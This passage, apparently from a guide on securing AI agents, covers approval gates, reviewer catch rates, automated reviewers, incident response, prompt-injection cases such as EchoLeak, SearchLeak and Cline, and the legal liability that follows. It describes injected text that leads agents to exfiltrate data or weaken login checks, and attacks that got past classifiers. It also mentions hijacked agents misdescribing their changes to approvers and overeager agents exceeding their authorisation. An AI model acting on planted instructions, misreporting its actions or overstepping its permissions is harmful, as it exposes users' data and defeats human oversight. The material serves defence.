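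It is better to approve the rotation as a whole than step by step, because the steps depend on each other and on their order. The approval still has to be exact. If planted text leads the agent to add the live database to the request, the head of security sees the wider permission before anything happens. If the text appears after the approval and changes the request, the request no longer matches what was approved and the program won't run it. An attacker who only gets an identical key issued early gains very little.

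### When waiting does more harm than acting

Cancelling a leaked key, by contrast, takes access away, so it easily passes the fourth test, and the company can issue a new key afterwards. The damage also grows with every minute of delay. Clinton cites a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research group, in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider, and argues that taking days to respond is far too slow for agents.

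Yet cancelling a key by mistake can take the application offline. Let q be the chance that the key has really leaked, L the loss for each minute that an attacker can use it, t the number of minutes until an approver answers, and C the cost of cancelling a key that was safe. On average, waiting costs qLt and acting at once costs (1 − q)C. It is cheaper to act at once when:

qLt > (1 − q)C

With invented figures of q = 20 percent, L = $1,000 and C = $10,000, the break-even wait is 40 minutes. If the head of security normally answers within ten minutes, the company should wait. At three in the morning, when an answer may take much longer, it should cancel the key first. If q rises to 50 percent, the break-even wait falls to ten minutes. The calculation assumes that the approver decides correctly and that losses grow steadily. If a thief could copy a whole database in the first minute, the case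 for acting at once is much stronger.

If an agent may cancel a leaked key without approval, an attacker could try to bring the application down by filing a ticket that falsely claims its key has leaked. The ticket agent should therefore not decide whether to cancel a key from what it reads. The alarm should come from something reporters can't write, such as a record of the key in use from an unknown address. A separate program can then cancel the key if the key is on a list that the head of security approved in advance. Issuing the replacement can wait for normal approval, since a new key grants access again.

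The company can test in advance which of its tools can cancel an access key. AWS's ready-made role for DevOps Agent, for example, excludes the service that manages access keys, so an agent with only that role could not cancel one in an emergency. Someone on call needs a credential for cancelling keys, and should practise using it.

The company may also need to stop the agent, because replacing a key does little good while a hijacked agent can use the new one. Claude Cowork has a switch that disables every connector for all users, including in sessions already running. Administrators can also remove access from particular groups or disable only the actions that change data in one connected system. Clinton advises companies to plan for all three before an incident. For the ticket agent, disabling code changes but leaving tickets readable would stop most of the damage and let support staff keep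 working while the head of security finds out which key leaked.

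## Why approvals fail and how to keep them effective

An approval gate requires a person's answer before an action goes ahead, but the person can still give the wrong answer. In the estimate for the ticket agent, the yearly chance of a successful attack was more than four times as high when the developer caught 50 percent of the harmful changes that reached them as when they caught 90 percent. Studies published in 2026 suggest that even 50 percent is optimistic for many kinds of review.

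### Five ways an approval goes wrong

People who answer dozens of requests a day tend to stop reading them, which security staff call approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 interview and survey study, software practitioners reported that time and fatigue affect how closely they watch an agent. Many users turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

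A reviewer may also lack the knowledge to judge a request. In 31 of the 105 cases, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. A set-up script can contain anything, but a request to run one looks routine. Anthropic relied on approvals when it launched Claude Code because most developers can read commands. Office workers often can't, so it built Claude Cowork around a virtual machine, a simulated computer with fixed limits.

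Approvals can also fail when the agent writes the summary of the action to be approved, because a hijacked agent can misdescribe its own attack. The ticket agent could remove a login check and call the change a repair, and a hurried developer might read little beyond that summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight of agents as spot checks and rules of thumb.

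An approval can also stay in force after the approved item has changed, as can happen with connectors. A company can keep a tool at one version if it runs on the company's own machines, but not if someone else runs it. The fingerprint check on the ticket agent's releases doesn't solve this, because it covers the company's code and not the code on someone else's server.

Finally, an attacker may deceive the user before the agent starts, for example by sending a colleague a harmful prompt to paste in. The user then approves the harmful action because they believe it is part of the job. An automated reviewer that judges actions by what the user asked for has the same weakness. Egress control can still stop data theft, and so can a second person whom the attacker hasn't deceived.

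### What the 93 percent figure shows

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of permission requests. By August it reported 97 percent and suggested that many users were approving requests by reflex.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are reviewing carelessly. If 97 percent of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97 percent of all requests. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex isn't subject to fatigue, yet it approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Claude Code users also rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude showed them, so they don't approve everything, but they may reject a plan just because they want the work done differently.

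In its May report, Anthropic also says that a sandbox that let Claude Code write freely inside the user's workspace, with no network access by default, cut permission requests by 84 percent. It also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Watching the whole run can catch an agent drifting off its task, but it is much less useful against the theft of a key, which may take a single step.

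### What people catch when researchers plant something harmful

Anthropic ran a coding study to test whether people refuse dangerous permission requests. It hired 1,053 paid testers without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The exact rate may not carry over to other workplaces, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and so had less to lose than most users, and because Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces these requests.

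The ticket agent's developer, by contrast, reviews finished code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an agent to write the code. In two of the six, the code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants resolved 28 of 71 such defects, or 39 percent. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of the defects and the six beginners 17 percent.

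Two other experiments asked people to approve or refuse an agent's actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes.

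*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice that an agent has been compromised, without asking them to approve anything. Its 303 participants did ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that the researchers had compromised. The researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual. With only a notice at the start, 8.6 percent said yes or weren't sure. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20 percent, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25 percent. Technical specialists did no better than other people.

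| Study | What people did | How common the harmful items were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | Approved every action by hand | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Answered ordinary approval prompts | Half of the requests | 45% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Checked an agent's code | Hidden defects in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Anthropic | Answered prompts while coding | One request per session | 13.6% |
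| Li and colleagues | Used an agent, with a notice at the start | Every task | 8.6% |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but people did worst when the harmful item was a rare interruption to other work or when nobody had asked them to look for one. Workplace approvals are more like those conditions than like an experiment in which half of the requests are malicious.

### One malicious request every 200 working days

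Suppose a reviewer answers 50 requests a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. The reviewer will see a malicious request once every:

10,000 ÷ 50 = 200 working days

The reviewer would see a malicious request about once every 200 working days, which is most of a working year. Someone who approved everything unread would be right 99.99 percent of the time and would see almost nothing to suggest that the habit was dangerous. At the 13.6 percent catch rate from Anthropic's study, the reviewer would catch one malicious request about every 1,470 working days, or roughly six years.

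Careful reading would take a lot of time. With the best display that Hossain and colleagues tested, the median decision took 33 seconds. At that speed, a reviewer who gets 50 requests a day would spend 28 minutes a day reading them, or about 92 hours for each malicious request.

Probably no one could stay alert for that long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the reviewer in this example has to get through thousands of harmless requests between malicious ones.

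If a sandbox removes only harmless requests, and these make up 84 percent of the total, the reviewer gets eight a day and has about six times as long for each. One in 1,600 is now malicious, which is still only one every 200 working days, so the reviewer gets no more practice at spotting attacks than before.

### Automated reviewers

Software can take over the routine decisions. Claude Code's auto mode runs a quick filter that leans towards blocking, then has a model reason more carefully about whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the two stages together blocked only 0.4 percent of harmless actions and caught about 83 percent of overeager ones, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

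The 83 percent figure is based on 52 real actions, of which auto mode missed about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent.

The result also measures overeager actions, not prompt injections. An overeager agent might delete the wrong branch or use a credential it found, but nobody chose those actions to get past the reviewer. In a prompt injection, an attacker picks the action and can keep rewording the planted text until it works. Anthropic lists the two as separate threats and tuned the classifier mainly for overeager actions and honest mistakes. It also tested auto mode on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and auto mode missed 5.7 percent. That test is closer to prompt injection, but the attempts came from a fixed set rather than from an attacker who could revise them.

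Trębacz and colleagues report that, in artificial cases, OpenAI's reviewer stopped 90.3 percent of overeager actions and 99.3 percent of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2 percent when they included injections that deleted or tampered with data, although they considered most of the additional misses minor.

OpenAI's reviewer did less well in the outside test of auto mode that Anthropic commissioned, which also covered Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03 percent of attempts when it had full access and in 5.83 percent with OpenAI's automated review switched on. The reviewer and Codex's sandbox together stopped about 69 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, although OpenAI has since updated the reviewer. The test is weak evidence about how well auto mode works, because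 only 0.09 percent of attacks on the Claude models succeeded even with auto mode off.

In Anthropic's own study, auto mode did far better than human testers at stopping dangerous commands, blocking 937 of 1,053. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so having them answer every prompt as a second check would have raised the total only to 943.

Those commands were clearly dangerous, however. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because auto mode doesn't check some file edits. Anthropic lets edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, reasoning that people can review them later. If the ticket agent removed a login check, that would be such an edit, so auto mode wouldn't examine it and the developer would have to catch it in review.

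An automated reviewer is safest when it changes who answers approval requests without giving the agent more permissions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn against relying too heavily on these reviewers. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which an attacker could mislead their reviewer, and Anthropic says its auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

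### The dispute over approval at scale

Security specialists disagree about how much human approval can achieve. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) raises the objection that companies will soon run agents by the thousands. The newsletter Resilient Cyber calls the human in the loop an illusion. By contrast, Sarginson (2026) argues in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* that a person should authorise agents' actions in a way that others can verify.

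The objection about scale is convincing for routine requests. If 1,000 agents each make eight requests a day and each request takes 33 seconds to read, reviewers have to read for a total of 73 hours a day. That would keep nine people busy full time, and the experiments suggest that they would soon miss most attacks. The objection is less convincing for releases and new access rights, which are much rarer and which a company can hold without stopping the agents' other work.

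Verified approval, for example with a physical security key, can help prove that the release manager rather than the agent approved a release, but it can't prove that the manager read the change. For serious actions, the company needs both proof of identity and a reviewer who is paying attention.

Many of the people in this dispute have a commercial interest in it. In SiliconANGLE's *Agent security in focus for Delinea* (2026), the chief executive of Delinea, which sells access-control software, promotes real-time authorisation for agents. Anthropic and OpenAI benefit when agents run for longer without stopping, and Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 percent more code changes. But two teams based mainly at universities, Li and colleagues and Dissanayake and colleagues, also found that people miss most planted problems, so the evidence against routine approval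 doesn't come only from companies.

### Fewer and better requests

The software company should start by cutting the number of requests and keeping approval for actions that could do serious damage. In Yan's experiment, one group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They got 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the overreaching actions than people who decided every case. Yan added some people to this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison a little. The group had chosen "ask me" for 114 of its 140 rules and, when asked, approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. The few "never" rules blocked every overreaching action they covered, which is a reason to forbid any power that the ticket agent never needs.

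The next improvement is to show reviewers what the agent will actually do. Hossain and colleagues compared four displays, with 20 people using each:

| What the reviewer saw | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
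| The same facts, with the consequence linked to earlier steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the gain came from giving people more facts. The benefit of arranging those facts better is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two displays could be anywhere from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. A clearer display can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and feel more confident in their decisions, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

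For the ticket agent, the service that stores the code should produce the comparison between the old and new versions. The developer should see this comparison beside the support engineer's instruction and the original ticket, with the agent's summary below. If the instruction was to fix a login fault and the comparison shows a deleted permission check, the developer can then see that the two don't match.

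A second reviewer helps less when a fault is hard to see. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of participants who resolved a hidden defect ranged from 8 to 75 percent, depending on the task. At those rates, at least one of two independent reviewers would resolve the easiest defect 94 percent of the time, but the hardest only 15 percent. To keep the reviews independent, the second reviewer should decide before learning the first one's opinion. It makes sense to reserve second reviews for logins, payments and access settings.

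In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI, because people who only approve an agent's work may lose the skill to judge it. They advise against choosing a reviewer who benefits from approval. A support engineer with a target for closed tickets, for example, would be a poor choice to review the ticket agent's repairs.

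### How to measure a reviewer's performance

The software company could measure how well its approvals work most directly by slipping one harmful change a week into the developers' queue and counting how many they catch. At eight requests a day, about one request in 40 would be a test, which would give the developers regular practice. The deployment system has to recognise the planted change and refuse to release it even if everyone approves it. Some tests should be as well disguised as a real attack.

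Reviewers should learn the results of their decisions soon after making them. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues resolved 28 percent of the hidden defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice may explain part of the rise.

A few tests are not enough to judge a developer. If a developer catches eight of ten planted changes, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent. After a year of weekly tests, 40 catches out of 50 would narrow the range to between 66 and 90 percent. It is therefore better to pool the whole team's results.

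Records of refusals and review times are easier to collect but harder to interpret, since a low refusal rate can mean careless reviewers or harmless requests. Changes over time are more useful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. But longer reviews aren't always more thorough. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment with 32 engineers, found that they took longer over code labelled as AI-written without examining it more closely.

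Mitchell and colleagues warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start changing their behavior to score well. A developer who knows the company times reviews can leave the page open and do something else. The company should therefore use the results to evaluate the approval gate, not to rank developers. If the team misses many planted changes, the company can send it fewer requests or keep the agent away from the login code. It should also replace the assumed 90 percent in its risk estimate with the rate it measured.

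## Who fixes, reports and pays when an attack succeeds

A team that catches 90 percent of planted changes will still let some real ones through, so the software company needs a plan for recovery. Researchers have written far more about preventing attacks than about recovering from them. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and counted 452 safeguards, of which only 14 repair a compromised system and two help with recovery. Security teams can take much of the rest of their plan from ordinary incident response. With agents, however, the text that caused the attack may still be stored where the agent will read it again, and the evidence may be split among several companies.

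### The response in order

Suppose the software company left the database key in the ticket agent's test environment, and the database's log now shows the key being used from an unknown address. An hour later, a developer notices that the live application no longer checks one kind of login.

The head of security should first stop the agent and anything it has set in motion, including queued tickets, pending deployments and requests to other agents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends freezing queues and blocking outgoing traffic at this point. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) covers hidden backdoors rather than prompt injection, but its advice also applies here. It also recommends turning off automatic forwarding and making shared storage read-only. These steps all work before anyone knows how the attacker got in.

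The agent should not run this step itself. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes software that detects an incident and then guides the agent to contain the damage with its own tools. That could suit an agent that has made a mistake without being attacked. A hijacked agent still has the planted text in its prompt, so the company needs an off switch that doesn't depend on the model.

Next, the company cancels every credential the agent could reach, not just the one someone saw in use. It then tries each one to confirm it no longer works.

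Before cleaning up, staff should copy the evidence: the ticket and its attachments, the full prompt, the tool calls, the agent's memory and the model version. The provider may hold some of these records and delete them on a schedule, so the company should ask it at once to preserve them.

Staff can then undo the agent's changes. They should start from the earliest suspicious ticket, since the one they noticed may not be the first, and compare every release since then with the code that developers approved. They may also need to restore data from a backup, which is possible only if the agent's credentials couldn't be used to delete the backups.

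Next, the company should look for planted text that the agent would load again. It could be in saved memory, summaries of old conversations, the project's instruction files, tool descriptions or the document index that the agent searches. It could also be in the original ticket, and if that stays in the queue, the restarted agent will read the same attack. Once the company has tested the agent with harmless planted text, it should restore access in stages, starting with permission to read.

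Notification can't wait for all this to finish, because some legal deadlines run from the moment the company learns of the incident.

| Step | What only the software company can do | What only a supplier can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Hold its own tickets and releases | Suspend a hosted product for all customers |
| Revoke credentials | Cancel keys to its own systems | Cancel keys that the supplier's service uses internally |
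| Undo changes | Restore its code and data | Repair the hosted model, harness or filter |
| Check stored text | Search its tickets and project files | Search stored memory that customers can't open |
| Keep logs | Save its database, network and release records | Save the records held on its own servers |
| Notify | Tell its users, insurer and regulators | Tell other customers with the same weakness |

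CoSAI warns that the response stalls when an incident involves several layers and nobody is responsible for detection, containment and repair. It expects platform providers to notify customers of incidents and commit to response times. The company should get those times in writing before an incident, along with the name of someone who can preserve logs at the weekend.

### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

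Sometimes the customer cannot fix the flaw that an attack exploits. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and documents. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how one crafted email could make Copilot send internal data to an outsider without the user clicking anything. The attack got past Microsoft's injection classifier and its control on links, which are both part of the application that Microsoft runs around the model.

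The security company Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, according to Willison (2025). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), and disclosed it in June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it. But for about four months, customers were exposed to a weakness they didn't know about and couldn't have fixed themselves.

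Requiring a person to approve Copilot's actions would have offered little protection, because the data would have left through a link in an answer, and answers don't normally need approval. A strict limit on outside addresses would have been a better defence.

A year later the security company Varonis found another way to get the same kind of data out of Copilot, which the EchoLeak repair had not closed. The Next Web reports that SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files after a single click on a link. Microsoft again fixed the flaw, according to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). This time the user did have to click, but the link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so a user asked to confirm the click would probably have agreed.

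### Cline's unanswered report and the wrong token

The Cline case closely resembles that of the ticket agent. Cline makes an open-source coding agent, and in December 2025 it set up a Claude model to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the model could run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compares this to letting every GitHub user run commands. A successful injection could then spread to the system that held Cline's publishing credentials.

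Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. He tried again by email and direct message but got no substantive reply. He published it on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline removed the agent and began replacing credentials (adnanthekhan, *Clinejection*, 2026).

Cline then deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which developers install its command-line tool. Staff checked a management page that listed no active tokens, but it didn't display the exposed one. The next day an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had cancelled all the credentials. On 17 February someone used the exposed token, which still worked, to publish an unauthorised version of the tool.

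The damage was small. For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, a legitimate agent they hadn't asked for. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft's security staff saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations. Cline found no malicious code and no stolen user data, but an attacker could have used the same access to deliver malware.

The failure lay mainly in how Cline had configured the agent and separated its credentials, and Cline made the repairs. It removed the agent, replaced its long-lived npm tokens with proof of identity issued for each release, and now tests cancelled credentials directly. It also checked every release since December on its four distribution channels against its own records. How the thief got the token is less certain. Khan thinks the bug-report agent was the most obvious way in but could not confirm it.

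Cline told Khan that maintainers already had to approve production releases and that this "helped reduce exposure". That may be true of releases made through Cline's own process, but Khan had found that the tokens for nightly test releases carried the same publishing rights as the production tokens. Someone who stole one could therefore publish directly to the registry without approval. An approval requirement would have stopped the February release only if the registry had enforced it.

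### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, whose report lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the thieves' methods. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attackers had taken over an engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October they used it to reach an internal AI tool, and through the tool they compromised two colleagues' machines. One of these machines held a token for deploying software, which the attackers used nine days later.

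The published accounts don't explain what the tool was or how the attackers misused it. The attackers may have planted text for a model to read, or simply used the tool with the engineer's access. The case severely tested the response to an attack, but because the method is unknown, it isn't evidence of how often prompt injection succeeds.

Binance suspended withdrawals, but AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that this alone couldn't stop every transfer. While the theft went on, Binance had to devise new procedures for revoking the attackers' authorisations, and the last transfer came nearly four hours after the first. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November and that Binance had promised to cover all customer losses. Binance has since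 rebuilt the wallet system and the AI tool.

The failures here were in staff computers, the AI tool's access controls and the permissions of one deployment token. Requiring approval for deployments to the wallet system might have helped, but by then the attackers controlled three engineers' computers. If any of those engineers could approve a release, the attackers might have approved their own. The approver would have needed to be someone other than those three engineers, using a separate physical key.

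Ori Segal, who runs a company that detects suspicious video calls, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's own AI was the only new element of the attack. He also said that an employee who suspects a job interview infected a work computer has to admit to job hunting to report it. Segal had no information that this happened at Binance, but he recommends that employers promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward. A support engineer who has pasted something odd into the ticket agent needs the same promise.

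### Which attacks count as vulnerabilities

Companies normally fix flaws after outsiders report them, and many pay for reports through a bug bounty. This system works poorly for prompt injection because no fix to a model can prevent it completely.

Some reward programmes therefore pay for reports of attacks that cause harm. Google's programme for AI products, as launched in October 2025, covers attacks that change a victim's account or steal data, but not jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content. OpenAI's safety bounty, launched in March 2026, covers third-party injections that hijack a user's agent, but requires the attack to work at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easier to check, but it also excludes serious attacks. An attack that works 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

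Researchers object when providers treat a harmful result as expected behaviour. In October 2025 Johann Rehberger showed that planted text could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's account. Anthropic first closed his report as out of scope, then said that this kind of data theft was in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake.

Providers also decline reports because the user granted the access. When the security company LayerX reported in February 2026 that a calendar entry could lead Claude's desktop extensions to run commands, Anthropic considered this outside its threat model, since users choose which extensions to install and what to permit. That reasoning has some merit, but a user who installs a calendar tool and a command tool hasn't knowingly agreed that anyone who sends an invitation may run commands. A clear warning about the combination would be a reasonable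 minimum.

The essay *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* opposes privately reporting each successful attack. It argues that blocking one attack text protects nobody, because another will work the same day, and that calling the flaw fixed misleads customers. It recommends that defenders share attack texts openly and quickly, as they do malware samples, and keep private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture.

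Khan's report would have been just as valid with different attack text, because the flaw was that strangers' text could reach a model with command access. Similarly, the EchoLeak report led Microsoft to close a route out of Copilot. But publishing attack text that works can help attackers. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that the person who attacked Cline found Khan's test code before Khan had announced the flaw, and used it while his report was still unanswered. Published text may also help attackers target other products whose makers have never seen it.

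A report that describes the untrusted input, the access behind it and the damage lets the provider identify what to repair. The success rate and number of attempts let the provider judge how urgent the repair is. The reporter can send the attack text to the provider privately as evidence. The software company will receive such reports too, so it needs a monitored address and a deadline for answering. Cline had an address and a page advertising its security audits, but nobody acted on the report for more than five weeks.

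### What contracts and insurance cover

Standard contracts leave most of the loss with the customer. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's services agreement contained few promises about performance, and the service was otherwise provided "as is". Customers were responsible for their own users and had to check outputs before relying on them. Both agreements generally capped liability at about what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months.

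Suppose the software company paid its model provider $60,000 last year, and a harmful login change costs it $2 million. A liability cap equal to last year's fees would limit its claim to 3 percent of the loss. To recover even that, the company would have to prove that the provider broke the contract, which is hard when the provider never promised that the model would resist every injection.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party against legal claims. The providers' main indemnities cover customers against claims that the service infringes copyright or other intellectual property, but not against claims from people whose data a hijacked agent leaked. In return, the customer indemnifies the provider against certain claims arising from the customer's own data or use of the service.

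A large customer can negotiate a higher liability cap for data breaches, a duty to preserve logs and a deadline for notice. A small customer usually has to accept the standard terms, but it should at least check how they define a security incident. If the definition covers only break-ins to the provider's systems, the provider may have no duty to help with a leak through the customer's own agent, because every request came from an authorised account.

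Insurance may cover some of the rest. Cyber policies commonly pay for investigation, notification and lost business, but an insurer might dispute a claim under a policy that covers unauthorised access if the agent used its own valid credentials. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. An insurer that adopts one can refuse claims that an older policy might have covered. The software company should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers a hijacked agent and how soon the company must report such an incident.

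### The Air Canada ruling

Commentators often cite a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), as proof that companies must answer for their AI systems. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after a death in the family, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay, suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

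The tribunal rejected that argument. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The ruling came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, although CoSAI attributes it to a Canadian court. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind courts. The case involved no attacker; Moffatt asked the chatbot an honest question and relied on the answer. The tribunal did not consider whether the airline could recover the money from whoever supplied the chatbot, or what happens when a third party plants the harmful instruction.

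The Air Canada ruling supports the narrow claim that a company can't avoid liability by blaming a chatbot it put in front of consumers. Courts elsewhere may extend this to hijacked agents. That seems likely where a company gave an agent broad access and ignored known risks, but a judge could decide such a case under ordinary negligence law without mentioning the ruling.

CoSAI also mentions a visitor who manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a new Chevrolet for $1. That visitor would have a much weaker claim than Moffatt, because someone who tricks a chatbot into an absurd offer can hardly say they relied on it.

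### European law

European Union law assigns some duties that contracts can't remove. These duties depend on a company's role, so one company may fall under several laws at once.

| Law | Who has the duty | What it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | The organisation that decides how personal data are used | Report a breach within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Since May 2018 |
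| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Model provider | Test for attacks and report serious incidents | Since August 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider and deployer | Oversight, logs and incident reports | August 2026 in the original text; see below |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Maker of software or connected devices | Give early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited flaw or severe incident | Since 11 September 2026 |
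| New Product Liability Directive | Maker of a product, including software | Compensate people for harm from defects | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

The AI Act's high-risk category covers listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and parts of critical infrastructure, as well as AI in certain regulated products, so an agent that repairs a web application probably falls outside it. If the software company used the same model to rank job applicants, it would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. The provider would have to design the system to resist attempts to manipulate it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, so a company has to check the amended timetable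 before relying on the original date.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a fuller report within 72 hours of learning about the flaw or incident, and a final report later. The Act covers products such as installed programs and connected devices, including the online services they depend on, but generally not an ordinary website sold as a service. It would normally apply to a commercial maker of a command-line tool like Cline's. If the reporting rules had applied in February, such a maker would have had to give warning within 24 hours of learning of the unauthorised release. Khan's January report alone would not have triggered that deadline, because he had reported a weakness and not an attack. The Act's requirement to have a policy for handling reports like Khan's applies from 11 December 2027.

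The Product Liability Directive is the most important change to who pays. An injured person has to prove a defect, harm and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers software however the maker supplies it, and a product's security counts in deciding whether it is defective. A maker can't reduce its liability to the victim because an attacker also contributed to the harm, or exclude that liability in its terms.

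Under the directive, only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. If the ticket agent's change let an attacker erase a user's family photographs, the software company might have to pay. If the attacker only copied them, the user would have to claim under data protection law, which allows compensation for harm from a breach of its rules. The software company couldn't use the directive to recover its own $2 million from the model provider.

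Whether weakness to prompt injection makes a model defective remains open. A claimant could argue that the maker knew of the weakness and sold the product anyway. The maker could reply that no current model is immune and that nobody can reasonably expect immunity. The argument that an agent is defective would be stronger if it had access to live data it didn't need, since the maker could have removed that access with existing methods.

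### Why a bank stays answerable

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, makes financial firms fully responsible for meeting their obligations even when they buy technology from others. If a bank's hijacked agent shuts down its payment service, the bank can't avoid responsibility by blaming the model provider. It must send its supervisor a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

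Under the same law, the bank's contracts must require suppliers to help during an incident, either free or at a price agreed in advance. Contracts for critical functions must also give the bank and its supervisor the right to inspect the supplier. So a bank can't accept standard terms that lack these provisions. The software company has no such law to rely on, but it can ask its suppliers for the same clauses, and would have to accept many of them itself if it sold its application to a bank.

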